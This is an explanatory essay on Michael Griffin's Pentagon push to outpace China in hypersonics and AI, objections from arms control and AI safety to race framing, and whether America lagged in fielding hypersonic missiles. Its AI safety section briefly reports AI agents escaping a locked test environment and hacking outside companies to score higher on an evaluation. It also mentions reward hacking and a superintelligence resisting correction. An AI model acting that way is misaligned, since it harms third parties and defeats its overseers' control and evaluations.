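# Michael Griffin on military technology and AI as a race with China

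## Griffin's office and his argument about China

Michael Griffin (born 1949) is an American aerospace engineer who served as the Pentagon's chief technology officer from February 2018 to July 2020. In that post he argued that China was becoming the main adversary of the United States, and that America was losing its lead in military technology, largely because it took too long to turn inventions into weapons that troops could use. His first concern was hypersonic weapons, missiles that fly faster than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre within the atmosphere. Artificial intelligence (AI) came lower on his list. Griffin hardly used the word "race", but politicians and journalists often describe the contest he had in mind that way, and many people in arms control and AI safety think the description is dangerous.

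### From missile defence to the Pentagon

Griffin made his name in the 1980s at the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran Ronald Reagan's programme to defend against ballistic missiles. He rose to become its deputy for technology. He discussed those years in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 13 April 2018. The transcript, *Regaining the Strategic Advantage in an Age of Great Power Competition*, is one of the two fullest statements of his views. He said he had been project engineer on the first American interception in space of a rocket under power, which took 16 months from the order to proceed in May 1985. Another mission, which observed Soviet boosters as they climbed from the launch pad, took 13 months from scratch.

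He was still in the Pentagon when the Berlin Wall fell. He later ran In-Q-Tel, a CIA-funded venture fund that invests in young technology companies, and from 2005 to 2009 he was administrator of NASA, where he pushed for private companies to carry cargo and crew. His time at In-Q-Tel seems to have made him comfortable with failure. He told senators in 2018 that nine out of ten young technology companies fail, and that they should, because they were experiments that did not work.

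Griffin was the first to hold his Pentagon post. In the defence authorisation act for 2017, Congress split up a large office that had handled both developing and buying weapons, and gave research and engineering its own under secretary for the first time since 1986. The U.S. Army (2018), reporting a speech he gave in Huntsville, Alabama, said he oversaw the Missile Defense Agency, the department's laboratories, an outreach unit for commercial technology and the best known of the group, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research.

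Griffin had little power over anything else. The Army, Navy and Air Force ran their own weapons programmes with their own money. On 17 April 2018 he joked to a House committee about his "broad and sweeping powers to offer advice", and at a Senate hearing the next day Senator Martin Heinrich asked what he meant. *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2020), the Senate Armed Services Committee's printed record of that hearing, records his answer. He said his office could not direct funding or programmes, so its role was "persuasive or advisory in nature". He wanted the authority of a company vice-president, who can order a change of course but leaves a programme manager in charge day to day. Because he could not direct money, he had to persuade people, which gave him every reason to make the case in his speeches as strongly as possible.

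### The argument

Griffin was guided by the National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon issued in January 2018 under Defense Secretary James Mattis. Its central idea was "great power competition", meaning long-term rivalry with China and Russia, which it ranked above terrorism as a concern for the armed forces. Griffin said he regretted having had no part in writing it, and he told the senators it should be "our bible".

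Griffin argued that the United States took a "holiday" after the Soviet Union collapsed. With no serious rival, it stopped doing the things that had put it ahead. At Hudson, he said he had distrusted the "peace dividend" even at the time, along with the Pentagon's willingness to let many defence companies merge into a few, which left it with less competition. Meanwhile, in his account, China studied how a superpower behaves. "We gave them the playbook, and they are executing," he told the senators. He also told them that winners never learn anything and losers always do, though this fits Russia better than China, which did not lose the Cold War.

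Griffin then told the senators that the United States had spent 15 years fighting terrorism and insurgency in the Middle East, which he called difficult and important problems but not existential ones, and that rival great powers were existential threats. He did not define "existential" for them, but in his usage it covers the end of the American-led international order as well as the end of the country. At Hudson he said that the United States could probably not withstand a full Russian missile attack, but that this was not the most immediate danger. He worried about China because if it could strike aircraft carriers and Pacific bases with hypersonic missiles and the United States could not respond in kind, a president would have to give way or use nuclear weapons. He saw a larger stake in the international order of sovereign states, open trade and the rule of law, which he believed China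 and Russia meant to replace.

Griffin's case for urgency was that everyone now has much the same access to technology, so an invention confers little advantage by itself. The outcome depends on fielding, which means getting a working system into the hands of military units. "It is not just about speed of discovery," he said. His office's prepared statement for the same hearing instead said that, with access nearly equal, innovation would set a superior force apart. But Griffin kept returning to fielding. SpaceNews reported that in January, in written answers for his confirmation hearing, he had already named fielding new capabilities faster than adversaries as the department's most pressing challenge.

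Griffin wanted speed in order to achieve what he called technical overmatch, superiority so great that an opponent cannot hope to win. He said America "will never win a man-to-man conflict with the Chinese" and could win only with better weapons. His favourite example was lasers. He wanted 100-kilowatt weapons on Army vehicles, 300-kilowatt weapons on Air Force tankers for self-defence, and megawatt weapons in space, all within about a decade. No adversary yet had such systems, and he thought the United States should have them first and leave others to catch up.

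Griffin's aim was to prevent war. When Rebeccah Heinrichs interviewed him at Hudson, she raised a common view in the missile defence world, that going beyond parity with China and Russia would start an arms race. Griffin called the pursuit of parity "intellectually bankrupt". He reasoned that when two sides are equal, a small gain can look decisive, and the side that makes it is tempted to use it before it disappears. If one side is far stronger, no small gain can tempt the other. He granted that such strength is expensive but called it "trivially cheap" compared with the Second World War, which killed 50 to 60 million people. He added that Mattis wanted dominance by 2028. His model was the Cold War, when governments of both parties agreed for decades on containing the Soviet Union and meant to win. He told the senators that if the United States restored that outlook, "we will actually never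 have to fight".

Griffin's case is coherent, and his point about small gains between equals is a good one. But Heinrichs asked whether reaching past parity would provoke an arms race, and he replied by explaining why parity is dangerous. Parity could be dangerous and reaching past it could still provoke an arms race. His premise that everyone has access to the same technology makes the problem worse, because any lead then wears away and a country must keep paying for overmatch as long as its rival keeps responding. Griffin accepted that cost, but he did not explain, at Hudson or in the Senate, why China would at some point stop responding.

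### Why America was slow

Griffin was at his most particular, and to my reading of the record his most persuasive, on the Pentagon itself.

Griffin told the senators that law and regulation were less of an obstacle than the habit of treating every mistake in development as an offence, which leads sensible programme managers to avoid any test that might go wrong. He asked them to judge him by results instead. They should hold it against him if he failed to deliver a 100-kilowatt laser for an armoured vehicle within a few years, but not if he tested two designs in the desert and one broke.

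Griffin also complained that Pentagon rules call for a list of requirements before a company can bid to build anything, although engineers do not know what to require until they have built something and tried it. A manager who must write the requirements first will ask only for what is already possible. "I am going to write a requirement for something I cannot get?" he said. According to Defense Daily's *DoD research chief acquisition rules threaten U.S. military might*, he traced the system to a time when nobody questioned American pre-eminence and officials could make decisions as if others would never catch up.

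Griffin cited old aircraft as evidence that development had once been faster. He said at Hudson that the SR-71 spy plane took 22 months to develop and that the F-117 stealth fighter took 32 months from contract to first flight. He contrasted these with a figure that had troubled the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, 16 years from stating a need to having a usable system. The comparison makes past development look faster than it was, because a first flight comes well before a weapon is ready for service and Griffin was citing celebrated successes from memory. He conceded part of this, saying that his own 1986 interceptor was a prototype that weighed a ton and could never have been used in war.

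Griffin's remedy was to build prototypes good enough for soldiers to use, find the faults while they were cheap to fix, and only then write requirements and start production. This required places to test, but DARPA had one wind tunnel for its hypersonic research, and Griffin counted at least 20 neglected ranges and facilities. It also required steady money ("I can deal with budget cuts. What I cannot deal with is surprises") and officials willing to use the faster forms of contract that Congress had already allowed. In Huntsville he asked his audience to find parts of their work to drop or shorten, since most of it added no value. Very little of this depends on China, so a reader who rejects Griffin's claims about dominance could still want the Pentagon to test early and accept failed prototypes.

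### Where AI stood

Griffin (2019), in *FY2020 Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, drew ten priorities from the National Defense Strategy, one of which was AI. His list begins with hypersonics and includes lasers, space and microelectronics. Broadway (2018), in *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare*, quotes him telling a conference on 9 April 2018 that AI was "an infant" field that might offer real advantages, and that the United States could not let others be the only ones to exploit them. He wanted to add AI to the older disciplines without losing any of them.

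One of his practical examples was defence against swarms of drones. He said at Hudson that a bomber crew in the Second World War could perhaps cope with six attacking fighters, but not with 106, and he hoped that software could learn to rank targets by distance, speed and apparent destination. He compared the task to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through many stops, and said that no optimal solution exists. An optimal solution always exists, but it is hard to find quickly when there are many stops, so he was right to settle for a good one.

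Griffin gave the other example in the Senate, citing a case that Mattis liked to use. He said that 52 percent of American casualties in theatre had come from soldiers "basically delivering the mail", by which he meant moving food, fuel and other supplies. A driverless truck in a war zone would not have to take much account of pedestrians or road signs, so fairly simple software might be enough, and he expected the Army to have such vehicles before they appeared on city streets. He gave no source for the percentage and did not say which wars or years it covered.

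Griffin was answering Senator Gary Peters, who had asked about a planned Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that would work across the armed services. Mattis had committed the department to it, and Griffin's staff were still deciding who should lead it and where to place it. Griffin had heard that 592 Pentagon projects involved AI, but only some of them belonged in the new centre. He said that if AI was going to have a leader, it had to be the United States. When Peters suggested that being first in AI might be "everything, in a lot of ways", Griffin replied that AI was critical but that he did not want to become "overly occupied with the new shiny object".

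By March 2019 each of Griffin's priorities had an assistant director, but only the one for AI reported directly to him and his deputy, because AI touched so many other subjects. He was more open on trade than his talk of dominance might suggest, saying that the country "should not wall off artificial intelligence", though it might want to protect certain sets of data. When Heinrichs (2019), in *Ensuring U.S. Technological Superiority*, interviewed him again that August, he said that hypersonics had been his highest priority the year before. He had since moved up microelectronics and 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, which he called "less flashy but even more important". He explained that the push on 5G came from the Secretary of Defense's level and that he had known less about the subject than others did, adding, "I'm not czar." AI did not come up in the interview.

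In these appearances, Griffin talked about trucks and target lists. He did not discuss AI systems that might match people across most kinds of work or escape human control. Anyone who cites him in support of a race to build the most powerful AI is extending his argument beyond what he said.

### Who spoke of a race

Several phrases from 2018 are no longer reliably attributed to their speakers. Breaking Defense's *China Conducted 20 Times As Many Hypersonics Tests As US* quoted Griffin telling a defence industry audience in March that China had "set itself on the course of becoming our primary adversary", a description of where China was heading. The same article quotes the phrase "pacing threat", but that came from Heather Wilson, then Secretary of the Air Force, who had used it to describe China the month before.

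At the April hearing, Senator Heinrich said the country was "in a race to build future technologies", and Senator Peters spoke of "the race with the Chinese" over self-driving vehicles. Griffin spoke of "constant competition" and of global superpower competition, and came closest to calling it a race when he said "we have to run faster". He did not call the rivalry a race in either Hudson conversation or in his written statement of 2019.

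At the conference on 9 April 2018, Griffin said that an AI arms race "might be" under way, "but we're not yet in it". MIT Technology Review's *The US military desperately wants to weaponize AI* (2018) quotes him more fully, adding that America's adversaries understood the uses of machine learning and it was time America did too. Other reports dropped his hedging. C4ISRNET's *DoD official US not part of AI arms race* (2018) had him describing an "ongoing" arms race, and the headline of the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon official says America must join an arms race in weaponry* (2018) turned his remark into a call to enter one. The second reading is fair to his general meaning, since he plainly wanted more effort. Whatever he called it, he wanted to outpace America's adversaries and make them worry about catching up, which is most of what people mean by a race.

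### Since leaving office

Griffin left the Pentagon in July 2020. By 2023 he was advising Castelion, a start-up that develops hypersonic weapons, which gives him a stake in a technology he had pushed for in government.

His best-known recent remarks on China concern the Moon. On 4 December 2025 he testified about China's space programme to a House subcommittee (Tingley, 2025, *We have lost a lot of time*). NASA planned to land astronauts using a SpaceX lander refuelled in orbit, which would take perhaps a dozen launches. Griffin said the plan "cannot work", because the propellant would almost certainly boil away while the lander waited for the remaining flights. He wanted NASA to cancel the landing mission, Artemis III, and all later Artemis flights, and start over. He accepted that China might then land first, but said the greater risk was "failing to commit to what winning really means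 in the long run".

Griffin had demanded speed throughout his time in office, so his accepting this suggests that he cares more about who holds a position for decades than about who arrives first, though he still spoke of winning. Another witness, Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, went further. SpacePolicyOnline's *Getting Back to the Moon Before China No Sure Bet* (2025) quotes his testimony that if this was a race, it would end only with the rise and fall of nations.

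NASA revised its Artemis plan rather than starting over. By October 2026, according to Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*, it had turned Artemis III into a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to the next mission, in 2028, still with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. China's stated goal is to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030.

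## The objections to race framing from arms control and AI safety

Griffin did not explain why China would ever stop responding to new American weapons. Arms control specialists start with that response, so their objection applies directly to him. Most AI safety writers criticise the race to build machines more capable than people, which Griffin did not discuss. Their arguments apply to him only where he shares an assumption with the people they are criticising.

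### The security dilemma

A missile that one country buys to protect its ships can also sink its neighbour's. The neighbour then buys missiles too, and the first country feels less safe than before, though neither wanted a war. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Robert Jervis gave the usual definition in 1978, which is that much of what a state does to make itself more secure makes other states less secure.

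Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that a state can benefit from arming even when it makes a rival less secure, since this may deter the rival from attacking. The harm comes from the rival's reaction. Both sides may spend heavily and finish with the same balance as before, or they may bring in weapons that leave both worse off. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French research. Gas added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither much advantage.

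Even if overwhelming strength deters war, as Griffin argues, the years before a country achieves it may be dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. If Mattis wanted dominance by 2028, China had ten years' notice and could act before the US achieved it.

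Nuclear weapons make that kind of war less likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival merely to stop its AI programme, and the same caution should discourage an attack over a missile programme. The more likely cost of Griffin's policy is endless spending, which he had accepted. His supporters can also fairly reply to calls for restraint that China might not match it. For years the United States chose not to build hypersonic weapons, while China went ahead. Glaser himself argued that a state is sometimes right to arm even when it knows its rival will arm in return.

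Theory cannot settle whether China arms mainly because the United States does or for reasons of its own. American restraint might slow China down in the first case, but would only leave America weaker in the second.

### The missile gap

Governments also have to guess at weapons their rivals have not built yet. Officials tend to guess high because they would rather waste money than risk losing a war. The standard example is the "missile gap". In August 1958 an American National Intelligence Estimate said that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961 analysts had photographs from the first spy satellites and had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four missiles ready for use, fewer than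 the United States had.

The United States kept building after the discovery and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, conceded that American superiority was greater than the government had planned or needed, because it had prepared for a possible Soviet build-up that at first did not happen. The Soviet Union later built up its forces and passed the American total around 1970.

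This precedent is a good reason to check Griffin's figures, but it doesn't show that he exaggerated. Estimates can also be too low, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before most American analysts expected. Griffin also relied partly on flight tests China had already conducted, which are better evidence than a forecast.

### Whether AI is an arms race

Scharre, who directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, criticises Griffin by name for his language. He cites Griffin's 2018 "not yet in it" remark as one sign of how common the phrase "AI arms race" had become. Scharre argues that no such race exists, so the two men agree on the literal question of whether one is under way.

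Scharre uses a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more comparable rivals, driven by the competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. Scharre contrasts this with an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. He told the podcast host Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 percent and that the real contest was over which military's culture could adopt the technology.

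The comparison is a little loose because Wallace's test concerns growth, and AI's share of the budget does not show how fast that share is rising. It does show that AI was too small to drive the total, since doubling AI spending in one year would have added only about 0.7 percent to the budget. This does little to weaken Griffin's case, since his first concern was missiles and he would have been glad to see AI spending grow faster.

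Scharre's warning about safety is more serious, and it does not depend on the definition. In an article that CNAS (2019) summarised, he had already argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe AI. By 2021 he had a good example from ordinary engineering, the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft that crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, its managers had flown only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in which 19 of the 30 died.

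Griffin could reply that the Pentagon's problem is slowness, but a slow bureaucracy can still rush the wrong step. Scharre's example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years to get from conception to deployment.

This criticism is fairly weak against Griffin, because he wanted more and earlier tests and wanted senators to forgive the ones that failed. But he also wanted his staff to drop work that added no value, and it is hard to know in advance which safety checks add none. This is harder for machine learning systems, whose flaws may stay hidden until conditions change, than for a laser that plainly fails when it breaks in the desert.

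Scharre also worries about the speed of battle. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Commanders could then find that a war had escalated before they understood it. He compares this to the "flash crashes" that automated trading has caused in financial markets, but a regulator can halt trading for everyone, and no regulator can halt a war. Griffin's wish for software that would rank the targets in a drone swarm is a small step towards letting machines make such decisions, but Scharre accepts automation for the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles, where people are too slow. He wants the United States to keep competing in AI, test its systems more thoroughly, and stop claiming that there is an arms race.

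### The AI safety case

AI safety researchers worry that the winner of an AI race, unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, might lose control of what it had built. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Those agents were far short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A superintelligent system might resist correction, and Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control it to gorillas trying to control humans.

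Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI systems do or do not threaten human survival. But whatever the level of risk, a race makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to find such faults.

In an early paper on the subject, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three kinds of risk. They argued that the rhetoric of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation look naive and can start a real one. An actual race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. If someone wins, they gain great power, with no guarantee that they will use it well.

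The point about rhetoric applies to Griffin, because some news reports dropped the hedging from his remark about an arms race. The point about winning also applies, because he assumed that American superiority would be safe for everyone else, which other governments may find hard to believe.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the mathematics behind the worry that racing teams will cut corners on safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of a working AI and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

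A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who builds the AI, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a lead *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of success and the value of its gamble. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equal when

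*s* = *d* / *e*

The leader can raise its safety to *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, before the rival would do better to gamble. Safety cannot exceed 1, so once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the probability drops to 50 percent.

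These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. But the mechanism bears on race framing, because leaders who persuade their public that a rival's success would be a catastrophe raise *e*, the level of enmity. Griffin called rival great powers existential threats. If American AI developers took the same view of a Chinese success, in the model they would accept a very high risk of disaster to prevent it.

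Supporters of racing can use the same equation. At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 also lowers the risk to 50 percent, just as the fall in enmity did. So a country that distrusts its rival can make itself safer by getting further ahead. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, the AI developer Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. That is close to Griffin's argument for overmatch, and in my view it is the best reply to the AI safety critics.

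It has two weaknesses. First, in the model the leader turns its whole lead into safety, because it gains nothing by winning more easily. Real governments and companies may prefer to use a lead to gain more capability, customers or weapons. Second, the lead that matters is over the nearest rival. If two American companies are nearly level, a long American lead over China gives neither room to slow down.

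The model is awkward for arms control too, because arms control has usually relied on openness, and in the model information makes disaster more likely on average. With two teams at full enmity, and capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67 percent when every team knows every team's capability. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a leader who can see a rival close behind will take risks. The satellite pictures of 1961 did good because they revealed a comfortable American lead, but pictures of a close race might have done harm.

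*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race if the winner gains a large advantage, however large the disaster they would share. In standard theory, investors wait when a mistake would be costly, but in this model waiting also means risking second place.

### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that a rival is trying to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The paper defines a racing country as one that avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

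Ó hÉigeartaigh attacked the assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of the United States and China competing for world domination through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. He argues that almost all the people promoting it are in the West, and that many stand to gain from it through investments or lighter regulation. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, traces the story through newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

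The motives of people like Andreessen are fair to point out, but they do not make the claim false. Griffin was a government official speaking mostly about missiles, and he cannot have learned his view of China from AI companies seeking lighter rules. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the contest between the superpowers is real. He describes two "barely controlled AI races" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one among companies and one between the superpowers, with little sign of an arms control agreement.

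*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who expected AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. He kept working on it because other companies would build the models anyway, and said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu was writing about companies, and he particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post is evidence that the pressure to race has reached Chinese engineers. It does not show that Beijing has set out to win a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent" on one.

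Both sides can use the word "yet". Supporters of racing can say that China may change its mind, and that a country that waits for proof will lose time it cannot get back. Critics can say that an American sprint is the surest way to change China's mind. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of Cambridge University essays whose contributors side with the critics, arguing that talk of a race is powerful because it can be self-fulfilling.

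### The proposals of 2026 to slow down

In 2026 employees of the leading AI companies took up part of the critics' case. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The blogger Zvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement describes "each company—and country" as under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore accept the strongest argument for racing, that one side's restraint may go unmatched, and ask for an international effort because of it.

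The difficulty is checking that the other side has slowed. Satellites could count missile launchers, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting" and that two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and proposes new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Limits on computing power should be easier to inspect than limits on software because chips and data centres are physical, but an inspector who can count the chips in a building cannot easily tell what they are computing.

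Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to combine slowing down with staying ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that building AI too fast is reckless, while not building it may leave it to authoritarian powers. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported the Chinese government's hostile reply. Beijing's objection is understandable, since Amodei wants to hold China back and his company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. He partly fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a racer, though he would also accept rules on American companies.

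Amodei (2026) kept to this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also welcomed the White House's moves towards a smaller step, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the terms of the 2013 model, he hopes to lower enmity and lengthen the lead at once. These are separate quantities in the model, but export controls that lengthen the lead may well raise enmity, as Beijing's response suggests.

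## Whether the United States was behind in hypersonic weapons, and whether it mattered

The missile gap of 1958 rested on forecasts that satellite pictures later disproved. Enough time has now passed to check Griffin's claim of a hypersonic gap in a similar way. China has put its missile into service, and American auditors have published years of detailed reports on the weapons that were supposed to match it.

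### How a boost-glide missile flies

A ballistic missile sends its warhead above the atmosphere. Once the rocket burns out, the warhead follows a curve that a defender can predict from brief radar tracking. A boost-glide missile starts with the same kind of rocket but usually releases its payload, a glider, at a lower altitude. The glider uses the lift of the thin upper air to go farther and to turn on the way. Hypersonic cruise missiles, the other main type of hypersonic weapon, use air-breathing engines.

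The glider's advantage is that a defender who sees the launch cannot tell where the glider will go. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), ballistic warheads of medium range and above also exceed five times the speed of sound, and a glider would not outrun one.

Griffin told Heinrichs in 2019 that a hypersonic glider "overflies air defenses as we understand them today" and passes beneath missile defences. It flies below space, the only place many American interceptors can hit a ballistic warhead, and above the aircraft and slower missiles that air defences mostly face.

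A hypersonic glider also stays below the radar horizon for longer than a ballistic warhead. A radar at sea level can see an object at height *h* from a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,370 kilometres. It can therefore see a ballistic warhead 400 kilometres up from roughly 2,300 kilometres away, but a glider at 40 kilometres from only about 700. At 2.5 kilometres a second, the glider covers that distance in under five minutes. Sayler (2024) notes in *Hypersonic Weapons* that late detection may leave time for only one attempt to shoot the glider down. Griffin thought even a single glider would be difficult to stop and a large raid impossible.

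Griffin thought hypersonic missiles would have to be tracked from space. In his view, long-range radars were already about as good as they would get, and the Pacific had too few islands, and the Navy too few ships, to carry enough of them. But America's existing missile-warning satellites sit in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, and he said hypersonic missiles were 10 to 20 times dimmer than the strategic missiles those satellites were built to detect.

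Brightness falls with the square of distance, so a sensor must be about 4.5 times closer to get as much light from a source 20 times dimmer. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up is more than close enough, but it has only about 7 percent of the Earth's surface in view, compared with 42 percent from geostationary orbit. Griffin therefore wanted many satellites in low orbit, handing off the tracking of a target from one to the next. He put a communications network first, because the sensors would be useless without a way to share their data. The Missile Defense Agency launched two prototype tracking satellites in February 2024.

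### The count of tests

In March 2018 Griffin said China had conducted 20 times as many hypersonic tests as the United States in recent years. Breaking Defense initially reported the figure as 20 percent more, then corrected it. Its article does not give the number of tests or their dates, or define what counts as a test.

Public reports from the period suggest a smaller ratio, between four and five to one. They list about nine Chinese glider flights between 2014 and 2017 and two American ones, a failure in August 2014 and a success in October 2017. Griffin may have been counting secret flights, or he may have included tests other than flights of complete gliders, since the article refers to tests of "hypersonic missile technology". In October 2021 General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the American total over about five years at nine and the Chinese total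 in the hundreds. His figures support Griffin, but they are not much of an independent check because Hyten was also a senior official drawing on the same kind of secret intelligence.

Even an exact count of tests would measure only how often each country practised, not how many flights succeeded or how many missiles a country could build. Griffin had reason to care about test frequency, since he believed engineers learn fastest by testing often and accepting failures. The two countries were also trying to build different weapons. The United States plans only non-nuclear gliders, which have to land much closer to the target than nuclear ones, and the Congressional Research Service expects them to be harder to develop than China's and Russia's nuclear-armed systems.

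### What each side has fielded

China showed its DF-17 missile, which carries a glider, at a parade in October 2019, and the Pentagon says it entered service in 2020. The Congressional Research Service gives its range as 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres.

Griffin told senators in April 2018 that Chinese hypersonic weapons could threaten carriers and forward bases thousands of kilometres from China's shore. That November, according to USNI News' *DoD Official* (2018), he named Guam, the Pacific carrier groups and Kadena Air Base on Okinawa. The DF-17 can easily reach Kadena but not Guam, which is about 3,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland. But China already had the DF-26, a ballistic missile that could reach Guam. Chinese state media call it the "Guam killer", according to The Washington Times (2026).

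In early 2018 the United States planned to have an "operational prototype" in 2023. The Army began its own programme in 2019, for a truck-launched missile now called Dark Eagle, and was also aiming for 2023. Judson reported in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* (October 2025) that the first unit would soon have all its missiles. In March 2026 the general in charge said it was "within a few weeks" of being fully equipped, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026). The same general declared it "fully fielded" in November, according to Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*.

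The United States therefore fielded its first hypersonic weapon about six years after China. The battery has four launchers and eight missiles with a range of more than 1,700 miles (2,700 kilometres), longer than the DF-17's. The Washington Times cites an American intelligence estimate that China has 600 hypersonic missiles and will have 4,000 by 2035. The 2035 forecast includes air-launched ballistic missiles as well as gliders. The estimate of China's current stock could not plausibly be wrong by enough to close the gap with the eight American missiles.

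Griffin was right that the United States was behind in fielding hypersonic weapons. It is less clear whether Dark Eagle or China's DF-17 works as intended. *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), found too little data to judge whether Dark Eagle is effective and expected enough only in early 2027. Early tests did not use realistic targets, so they gave no direct evidence of how much damage Dark Eagle does. Outsiders know even less about the DF-17's accuracy.

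### Why the American missiles were late

Griffin blamed the slow fielding of weapons on fear of failure and on rules that called for setting requirements before building prototypes. The record since then supports his complaint about slowness better than his proposed solution.

The Army and Navy share one hypersonic missile. Both used fast-track procedures that put prototypes first, much as Griffin had wanted, but both still fell behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) that the Navy is 24 months behind in preparing three destroyers to carry the missile. The first test from a ship has moved from 2025 to 2027, and submarines are to follow in the early 2030s.

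Much of the trouble was in the factory. Lockheed Martin can build six or seven missiles a year, but the programme needs 12. Its work instructions were written like engineering specifications, and many of the workers using them had recently left high school or vocational school. Kits arrived with parts missing, so workers took parts from other kits and sometimes had to take half-built missiles apart. A contaminated container of heat-resistant coating caused further delay. By April 2026 the missiles were expected to cost an average of about $67 million each.

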